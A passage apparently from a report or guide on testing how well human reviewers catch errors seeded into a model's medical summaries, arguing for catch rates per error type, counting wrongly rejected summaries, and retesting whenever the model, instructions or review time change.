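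Results for each type of error are more useful than an average. Suppose three quarters of the seeded errors are wrong values and the rest are unsupported conclusions. Reviewers who catch 95 per cent of the wrong values and 35 per cent of the unsupported conclusions will catch 80 per cent of errors overall, which hides how poorly they do on conclusions. The team should also count how many correct summaries reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

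The team should set a pass mark and run this test before using the model, then repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the time allowed for review changes. If the catch rate is too low, reviewers may need more time or a clearer display of the values. Blaming them instead would repeat the problem Green describes. If the rate is still too low after those changes, the doctors should go back to reading the curves themselves.
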